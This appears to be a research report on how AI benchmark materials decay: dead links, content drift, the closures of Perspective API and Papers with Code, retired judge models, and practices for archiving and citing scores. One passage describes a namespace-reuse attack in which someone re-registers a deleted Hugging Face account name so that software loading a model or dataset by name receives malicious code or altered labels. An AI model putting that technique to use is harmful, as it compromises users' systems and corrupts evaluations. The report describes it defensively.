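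The sample may be too small. The yearly shares imply about 90 Zenodo links from 2021 and 2022, but the number from earlier years and other archives is unknown. If there were 100 archive links and seven failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. Some of the seven may never have worked, perhaps because an author mistyped the address or forgot to make the record public. Permanent storage can't prevent such mistakes, and Liu and colleagues don't distinguish them from files that disappeared.

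Alrashedy and Binjahlan (2023), in *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?*, found far fewer losses on GitHub. By 2021, only three or four of 309 repositories (the paper gives both numbers) had disappeared, about 1%. Their selection method may explain part of the difference. They included only repositories that belonged to a paper's authors, and when unsure, they checked the owner's GitHub profile. This is hard to do when the repository or account no longer exists, so dead links were less likely to enter the sample.

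Neither paper compares links of the same age, which a fair comparison of hosts would require. Cao and colleagues come closer with a regression that includes both the age of a paper and the popularity of the site it links to. Each doubling of a site's popularity raised the odds that a link worked by 8%, while five years of age cut the odds by about 63%. By this estimate, having a thousand times as many links as another site offsets only the first three and a half years of a link's aging, so a popular host helps but doesn't replace an archived copy.

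### Machine-learning papers and datasets

The largest recent survey of machine-learning code is by Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*. It covers 55,377 papers from five conferences. A language model chose the address in each paper that most likely held the code, and software then tried to download the repository. Adding up their figures for the five conferences gives these rates:

| Year of paper | Likely code addresses | Failed downloads |
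|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,970 | 27% |
| 2022 | 4,875 | 24% |
| 2023 | 8,120 | 22% |
| 2024 | 9,331 | 24% |
| 2025 | 14,885 | 30% |

The newest papers have the highest failure rate, which suggests that link rot didn't cause most of these failures, since it should affect the oldest papers most. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that most of the failed addresses were unreachable, but acknowledge that the model sometimes returned a link to somebody else's tool. Such errors may be more common than they think. For NeurIPS conference papers, the model returned a code address for 73% in 2023 and 96% in 2025, and 41% of the 2025 addresses failed. Authors are unlikely to have become so much more willing to share code in two years, so many of those addresses probably never led to the paper's code.

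About a fifth of the repositories successfully downloaded for 2025 papers contained neither training nor test code, and some held only a short description.

Smaller surveys rely more on manual checks. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) looked for the artefacts of 104 papers on using language models to confirm software vulnerabilities, and could reach 59 on 8 August 2026. Two others were on a service that hosts code anonymously during peer review. Both links worked at the first check but had expired when the team returned to download the files. A third anonymous repository was a copy of a different project's benchmark.

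*Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026) reports that 356 of 609 language datasets had a working public link. The annotators grouped restricted-access datasets with those whose links were dead, so the other 42% can't all be counted as link rot.

*From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025) covers collections of software defects, which researchers use to test tools that find or fix bugs. About 5% of the datasets had never been public, and about 7% had been public but were no longer available. The causes included university pages that no longer loaded, removal from a hosting service, shortened links that had stopped working and accidental loss.

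### What this suggests for safety benchmarks

No survey appears to have measured link rot for safety benchmarks, or for Hugging Face datasets in general. The closest is *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks that lists 137 code repositories and 96 Hugging Face datasets as stale. But a repository that nobody updates may still be reachable. Chu and colleagues could open repositories for 27 of 31 benchmarks, and the other four may never have had a public one.

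Liu and colleagues found 4–5% of links dead in software-engineering papers that were probably three or four years old. Many safety benchmarks are now about three years old, since the catalogue has more from 2023 than from any other year. As a rough guess, a similar share of links to their main repositories may be dead, though the share could be higher if authors or hosts remove harmful material.

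A whole benchmark is less likely to be available than any single link, because a user may need several addresses. If the code, data, grader and documentation each have an independent 5% chance of being gone, the chance that all four are available is only 81%. If they are all in one repository, they will usually survive or disappear together.

### Content drift

Content drift may be more common than link rot, but it is harder to survey because researchers need a copy of the original page for comparison. The study of theses that found 23% of references dead also found drift in about half. About 12% of the software-defect datasets had changed since publication, while 7% had disappeared. Some changes were improvements, such as adding new defects or removing outdated ones.

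Depending on the conference, authors changed between 55% and 62% of artefacts on GitHub after it took place. Liu and colleagues can't tell from the update dates whether an author corrected a typo or replaced the data. A plain GitHub link leads to the latest version, whereas a Zenodo link leads to the cited version, with a notice if there is a newer one. That is a good reason to prefer an archive even if its links stop working just as often.

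The date on a page doesn't reliably show whether someone has edited it. Frew and colleagues compared archived copies of CDC pages from around January and March 2025 and found 957 that had changed while their "last updated" date stayed the same. Some of these differences may have been in menus, which the software didn't always remove. But one page dated 8 January lost a whole section between 24 January and 10 February.

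Live leaderboards are supposed to change, since every new model can alter the ranking. None of these surveys shows how often cited leaderboards or dataset pages drift, so the evidence consists of individual cases, such as the removal notice at the MATH dataset's old address and the redirect from Papers with Code to another site.

A more dangerous kind of drift occurs when a stranger takes over an old name. Hugging Face addresses combine an account name with the name of a model or dataset. Unit 42, a security company's research team, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. Its *Model Namespace Reuse* describes how an attacker can do this and recreate a model's old path. Software that fetches the model by name then downloads the attacker's version, which may run harmful code. The examples involve models, but dataset names have the same form, so a benchmark that loads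 its items by name is probably at risk too. A less obvious attack would be to change a few labels, which could alter scores without causing an error.

Web domains can also change owners. Alam and Graham describe a study of 27.3 million addresses, about 65% of which were dead in 2023, many apparently because nobody was paying for the domain any more. Anyone can buy an abandoned domain and put a new page at the old address, and a survey based on status codes would then count the link as working. How often this happens to research links is unknown.

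### Dead links and references that never existed

A reference can also fail because the cited work never existed. Language models sometimes invent references, but poor extraction can make real ones look invented. The first version of İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), in January, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research were untraceable. İlter corrected this extraction mistake in the November version by reading the references from the surveys' source files instead of the PDFs, and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14%.

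The first version had classed 939 citations as phantoms. Of these, 652 led to the cited work once İlter extracted them properly, and 208 matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables or captions. None was a fabrication. Nine of the 13 fabrications were in papers from which the original software had extracted no citations.

Nine of the fabrications combined parts of real publications. One gave the correct arXiv number for the paper Self-Refine but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Its link works, so a link survey would not catch it. Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, and some invented co-authors appeared more than once, which makes separate human slips unlikely. İlter points out that this doesn't prove a language model wrote them.

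The 0.14% may not apply to benchmarks because İlter excluded web pages, software and datasets, which authors often cite when they use a benchmark. Nobody independently checked the verdicts.

An archived copy from before the citing paper's publication is good evidence that a dead address was once real, provided the copy shows the cited work. The lack of a copy is much weaker evidence that the address was never real. In the Pew sample, about a quarter of the pages that still worked had no copy in the Wayback Machine. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that an archiving project for German university websites captured only 46% of the pages it could have reached. It also puts the yearly turnover of addresses at about 27%, so a page could easily appear and vanish between two visits.

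Suppose 1,000 references have dead addresses, of which 990 were once real and 10 were made up. If the archive has copies of 62% of the real ones, as in the Pew sample, about 380 real addresses and all 10 made-up ones will have no copy. Treating a missing copy as proof that an address was made up would be wrong in about 97% of these cases.

The official registry is a better place to check works with a DOI or an arXiv number, because it shows whether the identifier exists and which work it belongs to. A wrong identifier is still more likely to be a mistake in citing a real work than a sign of a fabricated one. İlter's automatic checks found 41 real works with faulty identifiers, about three times the number of fabrications.

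## Two closures: Perspective API and Papers with Code

The closure of a single service can affect hundreds of papers. In July 2025 Meta shut down Papers with Code, a site that linked machine-learning papers to their code and scores. On 31 December 2026 Google's Jigsaw unit will shut down Perspective API, which RealToxicityPrompts uses to score toxicity.

### What Perspective returns

Perspective takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Most researchers keep only the toxicity score and call a text toxic if that score passes a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7.

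The score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. If the scores were exactly right for such a set, a text in it scoring 0.9 would have a 90% chance of being toxic. In a collection where only 5% of texts are toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 32%.

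Perspective also reads only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. This doesn't matter for RealToxicityPrompts, whose continuations are at most 20 tokens long. But a benchmark that uses Perspective to score whole chatbot answers could miss a toxic final paragraph.

RealToxicityPrompts depends on Perspective in three places: the choice of sentences, the labels of the prompts and the scores of the continuations.

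HELM uses a fixed set of 1,000 of the original benchmark's prompts and the same grader, but calculates toxicity differently. It takes Perspective's score for the first section of a continuation, whereas the original benchmark takes the score for the whole continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues also found that HELM counts identical continuations once but still divides by five, so a model that writes the same toxic sentence five times gets a toxic fraction of 20% for that prompt instead of 100%. This probably happened often with some models, because HELM's default settings made them likely to repeat themselves.

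### 241 papers and a circular test

Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques.

The total is probably too low. The team couldn't get the full text of 57 papers, and when they traced the origins of the datasets they later scored, they found 12 papers that the search had missed. The split by use is less certain than the total because one researcher assigned the categories, and the answers of a language model used as a check matched only 80% of them, compared with 97% of the decisions about whether a paper belonged.

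A developer can use Perspective to filter a model's training data and then to grade the model. Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English, so the filter removes too much text in that dialect. The model then learns to write less of it, which improves its Perspective score. Part of the apparent gain in safety therefore comes from an error that the filter and the grader share, and no test based on Perspective can reveal it.

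### The scores changed years before the closure

In February 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues ran the RealToxicityPrompts texts through Perspective again. The same texts scored much lower than they had in 2020.

| Measure | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

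About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts in the table give 46%. Hartmann and colleagues repeat the 49% figure.

Many of the new scores are clearly better. In 2020 Perspective gave 0.87 to the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and in 2023 it gave the same words 0.01. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Several prompts whose scores rose contain swear words in unusual spellings or compounds, which the older version had missed. Jigsaw's repairs to its classifier made Perspective a better measure of toxicity, but its old scores could no longer be compared with new ones.

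The changes also affected the ranking of models, which runs from least to most toxic. HELM had published its models' continuations, so Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was less than six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its score stayed at 0.101. The least toxic models hardly moved.

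HELM's table combined scores from different versions of Perspective. Scores for recently added models didn't change, but those for some older models did. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should rescore a fixed set of texts each time it adds models. If those scores have changed, all the earlier models need rescoring too.

Studies of methods for making models less toxic had the same problem, because they often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA, a new method whose paper a conference had accepted only a few months before, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that could explain so large a change. The scores of competing methods changed by different amounts, so UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in its own paper, and an older method called DAPT compared more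 favorably.

Rescoring only the continuations creates a different error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many kept the 2020 labels for this. Of the 21,744 prompts labeled toxic in 2020, the 2023 version scores about 11,400 as toxic and 10,300 as non-toxic. If a model wrote toxic continuations for 60% of the prompts that the 2023 version scores as toxic and 10% of the rest, its rate on the prompts with the old toxic label would be about 36%. The model would look much safer than it does with the 2023 labels.

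### What saved scores can rescue

Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results. Perspective returned scores for 5.9 million of about 6.2 million records, and most of the failures were in languages it doesn't support. Each record has an identifier, the six scores and the time of the request, but not the text, so users have to fetch the texts from the original datasets. Some of those datasets contain social media posts that may no longer be online.

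The release includes 198,231 scores for RealToxicityPrompts, about two per sentence, presumably one for the prompt and one for the human continuation. A researcher in 2030 will be able to relabel the prompts by the 2026 standard, see which labels changed after 2020, and check a new classifier against Perspective on the same texts.

After Perspective API closes, nobody will be able to use it to score a new model's output. RealToxicityPrompts requires each model to write new continuations, which an archive of existing scores can't cover. A model released in January 2027 can therefore never have a RealToxicityPrompts score in the original sense.

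The release also can't restore earlier versions of Perspective. Until the end of December, a reader with access can rescore the continuations from a 2021 paper if its authors kept them, but only with the current version. HELM's continuations aren't among the 77 datasets, so anyone who wants a final set of comparable scores for the models HELM evaluated has less than four weeks left. Because Perspective has no public version number, the time of each request is the best available substitute. If Jigsaw updated the software between May and August, the release contains scores from two versions.

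A researcher could use the saved scores to train or adjust a classifier that imitates Perspective. The imitation would have to be very close, because toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. Suppose Perspective rates 1% of a model's continuations as toxic. The toxicity probability is then 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. If the imitation flags the same continuations and wrongly flags another 1%, it agrees with Perspective on 99% of the texts, but the toxicity probability rises to 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

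### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should own the tools they measure with, and derive ten requirements from Perspective's failures. The first five in the table are technical and the other five concern governance.

| Requirement | What the successor should do | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a fixed version that authors can cite | Scores changed without notice |
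| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying | Researchers used toxicity scores to measure hate speech or incivility |
| Contextuality | Accept information about the speaker, the target and the conversation | Replies that oppose hate scored as hateful |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree | Scores reflected only the software's confidence |
| Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately | An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97 |
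| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from what it evaluates | One company controlled it, and it graded models built with its own labels |
| Transparency | Publish the weights, training data and annotation rules | Outsiders could measure biases but not explain them |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and record their disagreements | Averaging hid disagreement about what is toxic |
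| Accountability | Have outsiders audit the tool and publish the repairs | Systematic errors could go undetected |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding over several institutions | The service ended when one funder left |

Reproducibility and independence matter most to someone who wants to repeat an old test. If Jigsaw had published each version of the model as a file, shutting down its server would have been a minor inconvenience. The other requirements mostly determine whether the original score was worth having.

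Some of the requirements are hard to combine. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that contextuality and transparency would both mean collecting more personal data about speakers, targets and annotators. For independence, they want no instrument to both label training data and grade the resulting models, but any developer can download an open-source grader and use it to filter training data. A private grader is easier to keep out of training, but it brings back the dependence on whoever runs it. Nobody has yet built a tool that meets all ten requirements, and Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what one would cost.

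Jigsaw tells users that tools inspired by Perspective are available, but it offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues assess the main alternatives and conclude that none is both reproducible and valid.

Detoxify is the open classifier that researchers use most. Its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so its idea of toxicity is similar to Jigsaw's. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. These are weaknesses in a new measure of toxicity, but the similarity to Jigsaw's idea of toxicity is an advantage when continuing an old series of Perspective scores. Users can also keep a copy of the exact model they ran. They still need to compare Detoxify's scores with the saved Perspective scores before using it to continue a series.

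OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories. It would recreate the old problem, because the name users call always points to the latest model, which OpenAI can change.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are models with downloadable weights that judge a text by a written policy the user supplies, so researchers can state exactly what they mean by toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues object that people rarely track versions of these policies, so two studies can use the same model and measure different things. This problem comes from how people use the models, and researchers can avoid it by publishing the policy with their results.

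Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new evaluations use human labels where possible, or open classifiers calibrated against them. This is sound advice, but human labelling would be slow for the full RealToxicityPrompts, because each model generates 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, or 2.5 million texts.

### How Papers with Code disappeared

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018. For each paper, readers could find the authors' code, other people's implementations and the paper's place on leaderboards. Anyone could add results, including those for private models. The site joined Facebook's AI group in 2019 with a promise to remain "neutral, open and free".

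Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) dates the shutdown to 24–25 July 2025, when users began to see "Bad Gateway" errors. Codesota offers a competing service, so it has an interest in describing the loss as large, but its dates agree with other accounts. Codesota says that within days the site's address redirected visitors to Trending Papers, a Hugging Face page that lists popular new papers.

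In a post reproduced on home.social's *#papers-with-code* page, the Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG), a project at Germany's TIB library, says that visitors to Papers with Code first landed on the site's GitHub page, without notice. Hugging Face announced a successor about a month later, so the redirect to Hugging Face probably came later than Codesota suggests.

On GitHub, users asked the owners to bring back the Papers with Code website and to add a note if the project had ended. ecosyste.ms' *paperswithcode/paperswithcode issues and pull requests* lists both requests as open.

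A redirect can be worse than an error for a reader following an old citation. A link to a 2023 leaderboard now opens a working page about other papers, so the reader may not realise that the leaderboard ever existed.

### What the surviving data lacks

Papers with Code had long offered its data for download under a licence that lets anyone copy and share it. It regenerated five files daily, covering papers, links to code, evaluation tables, methods and datasets. ecosyste.ms' *paperswithcode/paperswithcode-data* preserves the description of these files.

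The GitHub repository for this data was a poor backup. In April 2025, three months before the shutdown, it was about 3 kilobytes and contained only a description and download links, all to the site's own domain. Codesota still refers readers to this repository for the historical data, but unless somebody has since added the files or new links, the downloads depend on the service that closed.

The data survived because people had downloaded it. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds all five files, with about 576,000 papers, 300,000 links to code, 15,000 dataset entries and 2,250 evaluation tables. Codesota counts 9,327 leaderboards on the old site. That is probably compatible with the archive's table count, since one table can cover a task with several leaderboards.

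López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, write that the closure destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including benchmark tables and links to independent implementations. This seems too strong for the final state of the site, because the archive contains both, but it is fair for the site's history. None of the five files records edits, and a file that the site replaced every day shows only the latest scores. If a paper cited the leaderboard as it stood in March 2022, the final file can't show which model ranked first then, or whether somebody later corrected its score.

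ORKG imported benchmarks from Papers with Code in 2021. The earlier copy can fill part of this gap, since a reader can compare records from two dates. Individual pages may also survive in web archives.

The files don't contain the code or the test items either. They link to the code, and those links break about as often as other research links. The old site also had an API that let other programs look up results. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, nobody maintains the API any more, so software that relied on it needs rewriting even if the archive contains the same information.

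### A revival at another address

In May 2026 Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, launched a new version of the site at paperswithcode.co (the old address ended in .com). A week after the launch, the site had about 3,000 evaluation results, according to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026). An AI system reads submitted papers and adds the tasks, code links and scores.

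The new site is useful for finding current results, and it accepts papers from outside the usual preprint servers. It also isn't limited to models that anyone can download from Hugging Face's site, as the company's earlier leaderboards were. That limit excluded most leading commercial models, and with them many of the safety results readers most want to compare.

But it doesn't repair old citations. A link in a 2022 paper still leads to the .com address, and whoever runs the .co site can't control where that address redirects. Changing .com to .co by hand wouldn't reliably help, because the new site has its own pages and a different set of results. Even if it had a page for the same benchmark, that page would show scores from 2026. To repair the citations, whoever controls the old domain would have to redirect each old address to a saved copy of the original page.

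The revival also makes the name ambiguous. An author who wrote "according to Papers with Code" in 2023, without a date or a saved copy, meant a different database from the one readers will now find under that name.

### Losing a grader and losing an index

| | Perspective API | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|
| What users lose | A grader | An index of papers, code and scores |
| Notice | At least ten months | None that users could find |
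| What outsiders could copy | Scores, but not the model | The complete data files |
| Who kept copies | Hartmann and colleagues, and authors who saved their own scores | Hugging Face and ORKG |
| What nobody can do afterwards | Score a new text | Follow the old addresses to what authors cited |
| Effect on a benchmark | RealToxicityPrompts can't run as published | The benchmark still runs if a reader can find it |

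The loss of an index is easier to repair because most of what it contained also exists elsewhere. No benchmark stopped working because Papers with Code closed, and a reader who can no longer find a benchmark's code there can search for the title or write to the authors. This takes time, and it may not turn up an implementation by someone the paper doesn't mention. The closure also makes surveys harder, since researchers such as Chu and colleagues used the site to find repositories in bulk.

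Jigsaw handled its closure better than Meta did. Because it gave notice, Hartmann and colleagues could still do their scoring after the announcement. However, the February cut-off for access requests kept out researchers who had no account and heard the news later.

Far more of Papers with Code survived than of Perspective API, even though Perspective's users had months of warning and Papers with Code's users had none. Papers with Code's users could download its files and had a licence to copy them, while Perspective's users could save only what the service returned. A right to copy the whole resource protects research better than notice from the owner does, and it still works when the owner gives none.

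Either company could have handed its service to another organization. Meta did this in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, to the non-profit MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines, or to pass the project to a group that can maintain it. Releasing the models would let people run RealToxicityPrompts again, which they can't do with saved scores alone.

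### Judge models that companies retire

Perspective lasted almost ten years. Many newer benchmarks use a commercial language model as the grader, often called a judge, and companies tend to retire these models much sooner.

TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, has already lost its original judges. They were two fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's Curie model, one for judging truthfulness and the other for judging informativeness. OpenAI had taken Curie down by 8 February 2024. Ai2's *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B* describes replacements for both judges, trained on Llama 2, which anyone can download and keep.

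This made the test runnable again, but AI2 cautions that the new judges may not work on questions outside the original set, so anyone who writes new questions to avoid contamination would need to check the judges again. A TruthfulQA score can now come from the original judges, from AI2's, or from the text-similarity measure that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, and readers can't tell which from the benchmark's name.

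Other benchmarks face the same risk. *JudgeArena* (2026) lists the models that several tests of chatbot quality originally used as judges. Arena-Hard used a date-stamped version of GPT-4, while MT-Bench's judge is listed only as "gpt-4", a name that doesn't identify one fixed model.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) identifies the models used in 74,029 language research papers published since 2018. About 20,600 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these papers relied on at least one version that its provider had marked for retirement or already retired, and 34.3% relied on at least one that its provider had shut down. In 1,348 papers, none of the closed models used from these providers were still available.

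These figures cover models in any role, so they don't measure how many benchmarks have lost a judge. They are also minimum estimates, because many authors gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT". Only 14% of the mentions identified an exact version.

Switching to the provider's newest model doesn't restore the old measurement. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Moving from one MiniMax model to the next release did not reliably improve judging. In the Qwen3 family, only the step from the smallest model to the second smallest did. An evaluator who upgrades may therefore lose comparability with earlier scores without getting a better judge.

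*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends trying the new judge on a fixed set of saved answers before using it to score anything important. If the new judge is harsher by a constant amount, the evaluator can correct for that. If it ranks the answers differently, the evaluator has to rescore the old answers. If it cannot tell good answers from bad ones, the evaluator shouldn't use it.

Perspective's retraining falls into the middle group. Between 2020 and 2023, the score for the football club's prompt fell from 0.87 to 0.01, while the score for a prompt with a swear word rose from 0.11 to 0.89. No formula based only on the old score could have predicted both changes, so researchers had to rescore the texts with Perspective, which they can do until 31 December.

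## How to archive and cite evaluation material

Perspective's users could save its scores but not the model behind them, and Papers with Code's data survived only because people had downloaded it. The makers of a new benchmark can avoid both problems by depositing everything another person needs to repeat the test on a site they don't run themselves, before anyone cites a score. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend planning the archive while creating the benchmark. Archiving is also easiest then, because the files are in one place and the people who wrote them are still on the project.

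### What to deposit

| Part | What to include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Items and labels | Every item with a permanent ID, its label and its source | A repaired copy has different items, as happened with MATH-Hard |
| Grader | The exact prompt and the model weights, or every saved score if the grader runs on a company's server | Nobody can tell whether a score changed because of the model or the grader |
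| Code | The source code with exact library versions, or a container | A library update breaks it, or changes the scores |
| Settings | Number of attempts, randomness, length limits, tools, and the treatment of refusals and invalid replies | Readers compare a score from 5 attempts with one from 25 |
| Raw outputs | Every reply, with its item ID, verdict and time of request | Nobody can rescore old models with a new grader |
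| Changelog | The date, reason and affected items for each change | Two scores look comparable but aren't |
| Contact | A named person and an address that will outlast their job | Nobody can explain a gap or approve a request for access |

Raw outputs need the most care, because nobody can recreate them once the model has been retired. They usually take up little space. A refusal test with 400 items and five 2,000-character answers to each produces about 4 megabytes per model. RealToxicityPrompts produces 2.5 million short continuations per model, or roughly 250 megabytes. Both would fit on any of the four hosting platforms that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) prefers, which all allow at least 200 gigabytes per dataset.

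If the grader is a commercial model, the benchmark's makers can't deposit its weights. They can instead deposit a few hundred hand-labelled answers, along with the grader's verdicts on them, so that later evaluators can check a replacement. With 300 answers and 90% agreement, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a poor replacement.

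Lock files and containers are two common ways to preserve the software that the code depends on. A lock file lists the exact version of each library, but the installer still has to download those versions. A container packages the libraries with the code, so it works even after they disappear from the web. It is larger, and it doesn't include the graphics driver or any remote service that the code calls. Depositing both is sensible, since people can read a lock file long after they can no longer open the container.

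Chu and colleagues offer benchmark authors a checklist that includes documentation and ethics. Most of its steps take little time, but finding a lasting contact is harder because many benchmark authors are students. A shared institutional address is safer than a personal one.

### What each tool guarantees

Some archiving tools give an object a lasting name, some prove that a file is the right one, and some keep a copy. Readers often assume that a tool that does one of these jobs also does the others.

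| Tool | What it guarantees | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| DOI | The name stays registered | The files still exist |
| Checksum | A file is identical to the one the author had | Anyone still has the file, or its labels are right |
| Commit hash | The code is in exactly the cited state | The repository is still online |
| Software Heritage identifier | The code matches the identifier, wherever the copy came from | The archive has a copy |
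| Croissant metadata | Software can read a description of the dataset | The description is true or still current |
| Web-archive snapshot | A page returned this content on this date | The archive also saved the files behind the page |

DataCite, which registers many DOIs for research data, states in *DOI Persistence* that nobody can delete a DOI. The object it names can still disappear. CRKN, a Canadian library network, advises owners of a deleted item to change its DOI from "findable" to "registered". The DOI then no longer appears in DataCite's search, but it still resolves.

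Zenodo, a free research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives each version of a deposit its own DOI. It also provides one DOI for the whole series, which leads to the newest version. Authors should cite the DOI of the version they used, because the series DOI, like a plain GitHub link, can lead readers to a later version.

Hugging Face also issues DOIs, through DataCite. Its *Hub documentation* explains that once a dataset has a DOI, the owner can no longer delete it, rename it or change who can see it. Owners who update a dataset can generate a new DOI for the new revision, but they have to remember to do so. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing DOI*, datasets with DOIs should persist forever, but an owner can still ask the support team to delete one, so their persistence depends on company policy. A DOI would probably not have kept MATH available, because Hugging Face would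 still have had to deal with the copyright complaint.

San Joaquin and colleagues want benchmark makers to use DOIs as version labels and show the version next to the benchmark's name. If a developer tested a model before a version change, readers would assume the developer used the older version. This works if the developer gives the date of the test. A publication date isn't enough, because a system card published a week after the change may report tests from a month before it.

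A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. If someone corrects a single label, the string changes completely, and the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Harmless changes, such as compressing the file or saving it with different line endings, also change the checksum, so authors should state exactly which file they used. They should also print the checksum in the paper, because anyone who can replace a file on a server can usually replace the checksum next to it.

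Git, the software behind GitHub, gives every saved state of a project a commit hash, calculated from the files and the project's earlier history. The hash always refers to the same state, whereas a branch name such as "main" points to a new one after each update. For very large files, many projects save only a pointer in Git. The pointer contains a checksum that lets a reader recognise the right file, but the file itself may not be available.

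GitHub doesn't promise to keep anything permanently. Alrashedy and Binjahlan found links to Zenodo archives in only 77 of 1,243 software-engineering papers that linked to code. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, copies public code from GitHub and similar sites. Its identifiers became an international standard in 2025. Authors should ask Software Heritage to copy their repository and check that it has done so, because anyone can calculate an identifier from a repository's files, even if the archive doesn't hold the code. The copy doesn't include datasets or model weights that the code downloads from elsewhere.

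Web archives work well for system cards and announcements but often fail on leaderboards. Many leaderboard pages load their scores from a server after the page opens, so the archive may save an empty table. Anyone who cites a leaderboard should check that the snapshot shows the scores and also save them as a plain file.

### What NeurIPS requires

Conference rules matter because they reach authors while their files are still in order. In 2025, NeurIPS's *Instruction Guide* began requiring dataset authors to supply Croissant metadata, a file that describes a dataset in a form software can read. The 2026 rules add "responsible AI" fields, where authors must state the dataset's limitations, known biases, social impact, sources and method of collection, and any personal information it contains. They must also state which real-world concept the data is meant to measure and for which uses they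 have shown that it does.

The sources field could be especially useful for safety benchmarks. If every benchmark maker filled it in, a developer could identify which StrongREJECT items came from AdvBench without comparing the texts.

Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warned in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset without these fields. Under the hosting rules, missing fields can be grounds for rejection, and the chairs can reject a paper without review if the Croissant file is invalid or the data is inaccessible. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers also requires code at submission when the main contribution is something others will run, such as a benchmark suite. If a paper is accepted, its authors must make their data and code public by the deadline for the final version.

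The NeurIPS rules are much stricter about describing a dataset than about preserving it. NeurIPS wants new datasets to "remain available long-term" but doesn't set a number of years. Its list of required Croissant fields includes each file's address and format, but no checksum and no version number for the dataset. An author can therefore follow every rule without giving readers a way to tell whether a file has changed.

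The hosting rules also apply only to datasets, not to test environments. Many newer safety tests put an AI agent in a simulated office or computer network, so the rules don't cover them. Developers can put the code for these tests on GitHub without archiving a copy.

### A full citation of one score

Suppose a paper contains this sentence about an invented model and benchmark:

> Model M refuses 98% of harmful requests (RefusalTest; Lee et al., 2025).

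A reader in 2030 could find the paper by Lee and colleagues but could not tell which items, grader or version of the model produced the score. A full citation would look like this:

> Model M (version 2026-10-14, tested 3 November 2026) refused 392 of 400 requests in RefusalTest 2.1. Items: SHA-256 9f2c…e41a. Code: commit 7b1d…03ca. Grader: JudgeModel-8B, revision c55e…, prompt 4. Settings: one attempt, temperature 0, limit of 1,024 tokens, no system prompt, invalid replies counted as failures. Source: Model M system card, revision of 20 November 2026, archived 21 November 2026. Outputs: Zenodo, version DOI.

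The hashes are shortened here, but a real citation needs them in full.

| Field | Later question it answers |
|---|---|
| Count of passes and items | How much of the difference from another score could be luck? |
| Benchmark version | Did the makers change the test before or after this run? |
| Item-set checksum | Is the file I found the one the testers used? |
| Code commit | Which program sent the requests and calculated the total? |
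| Grader version and prompt | Who or what decided that a reply was a refusal? |
| Model version and test date | Has the company changed the model since? |
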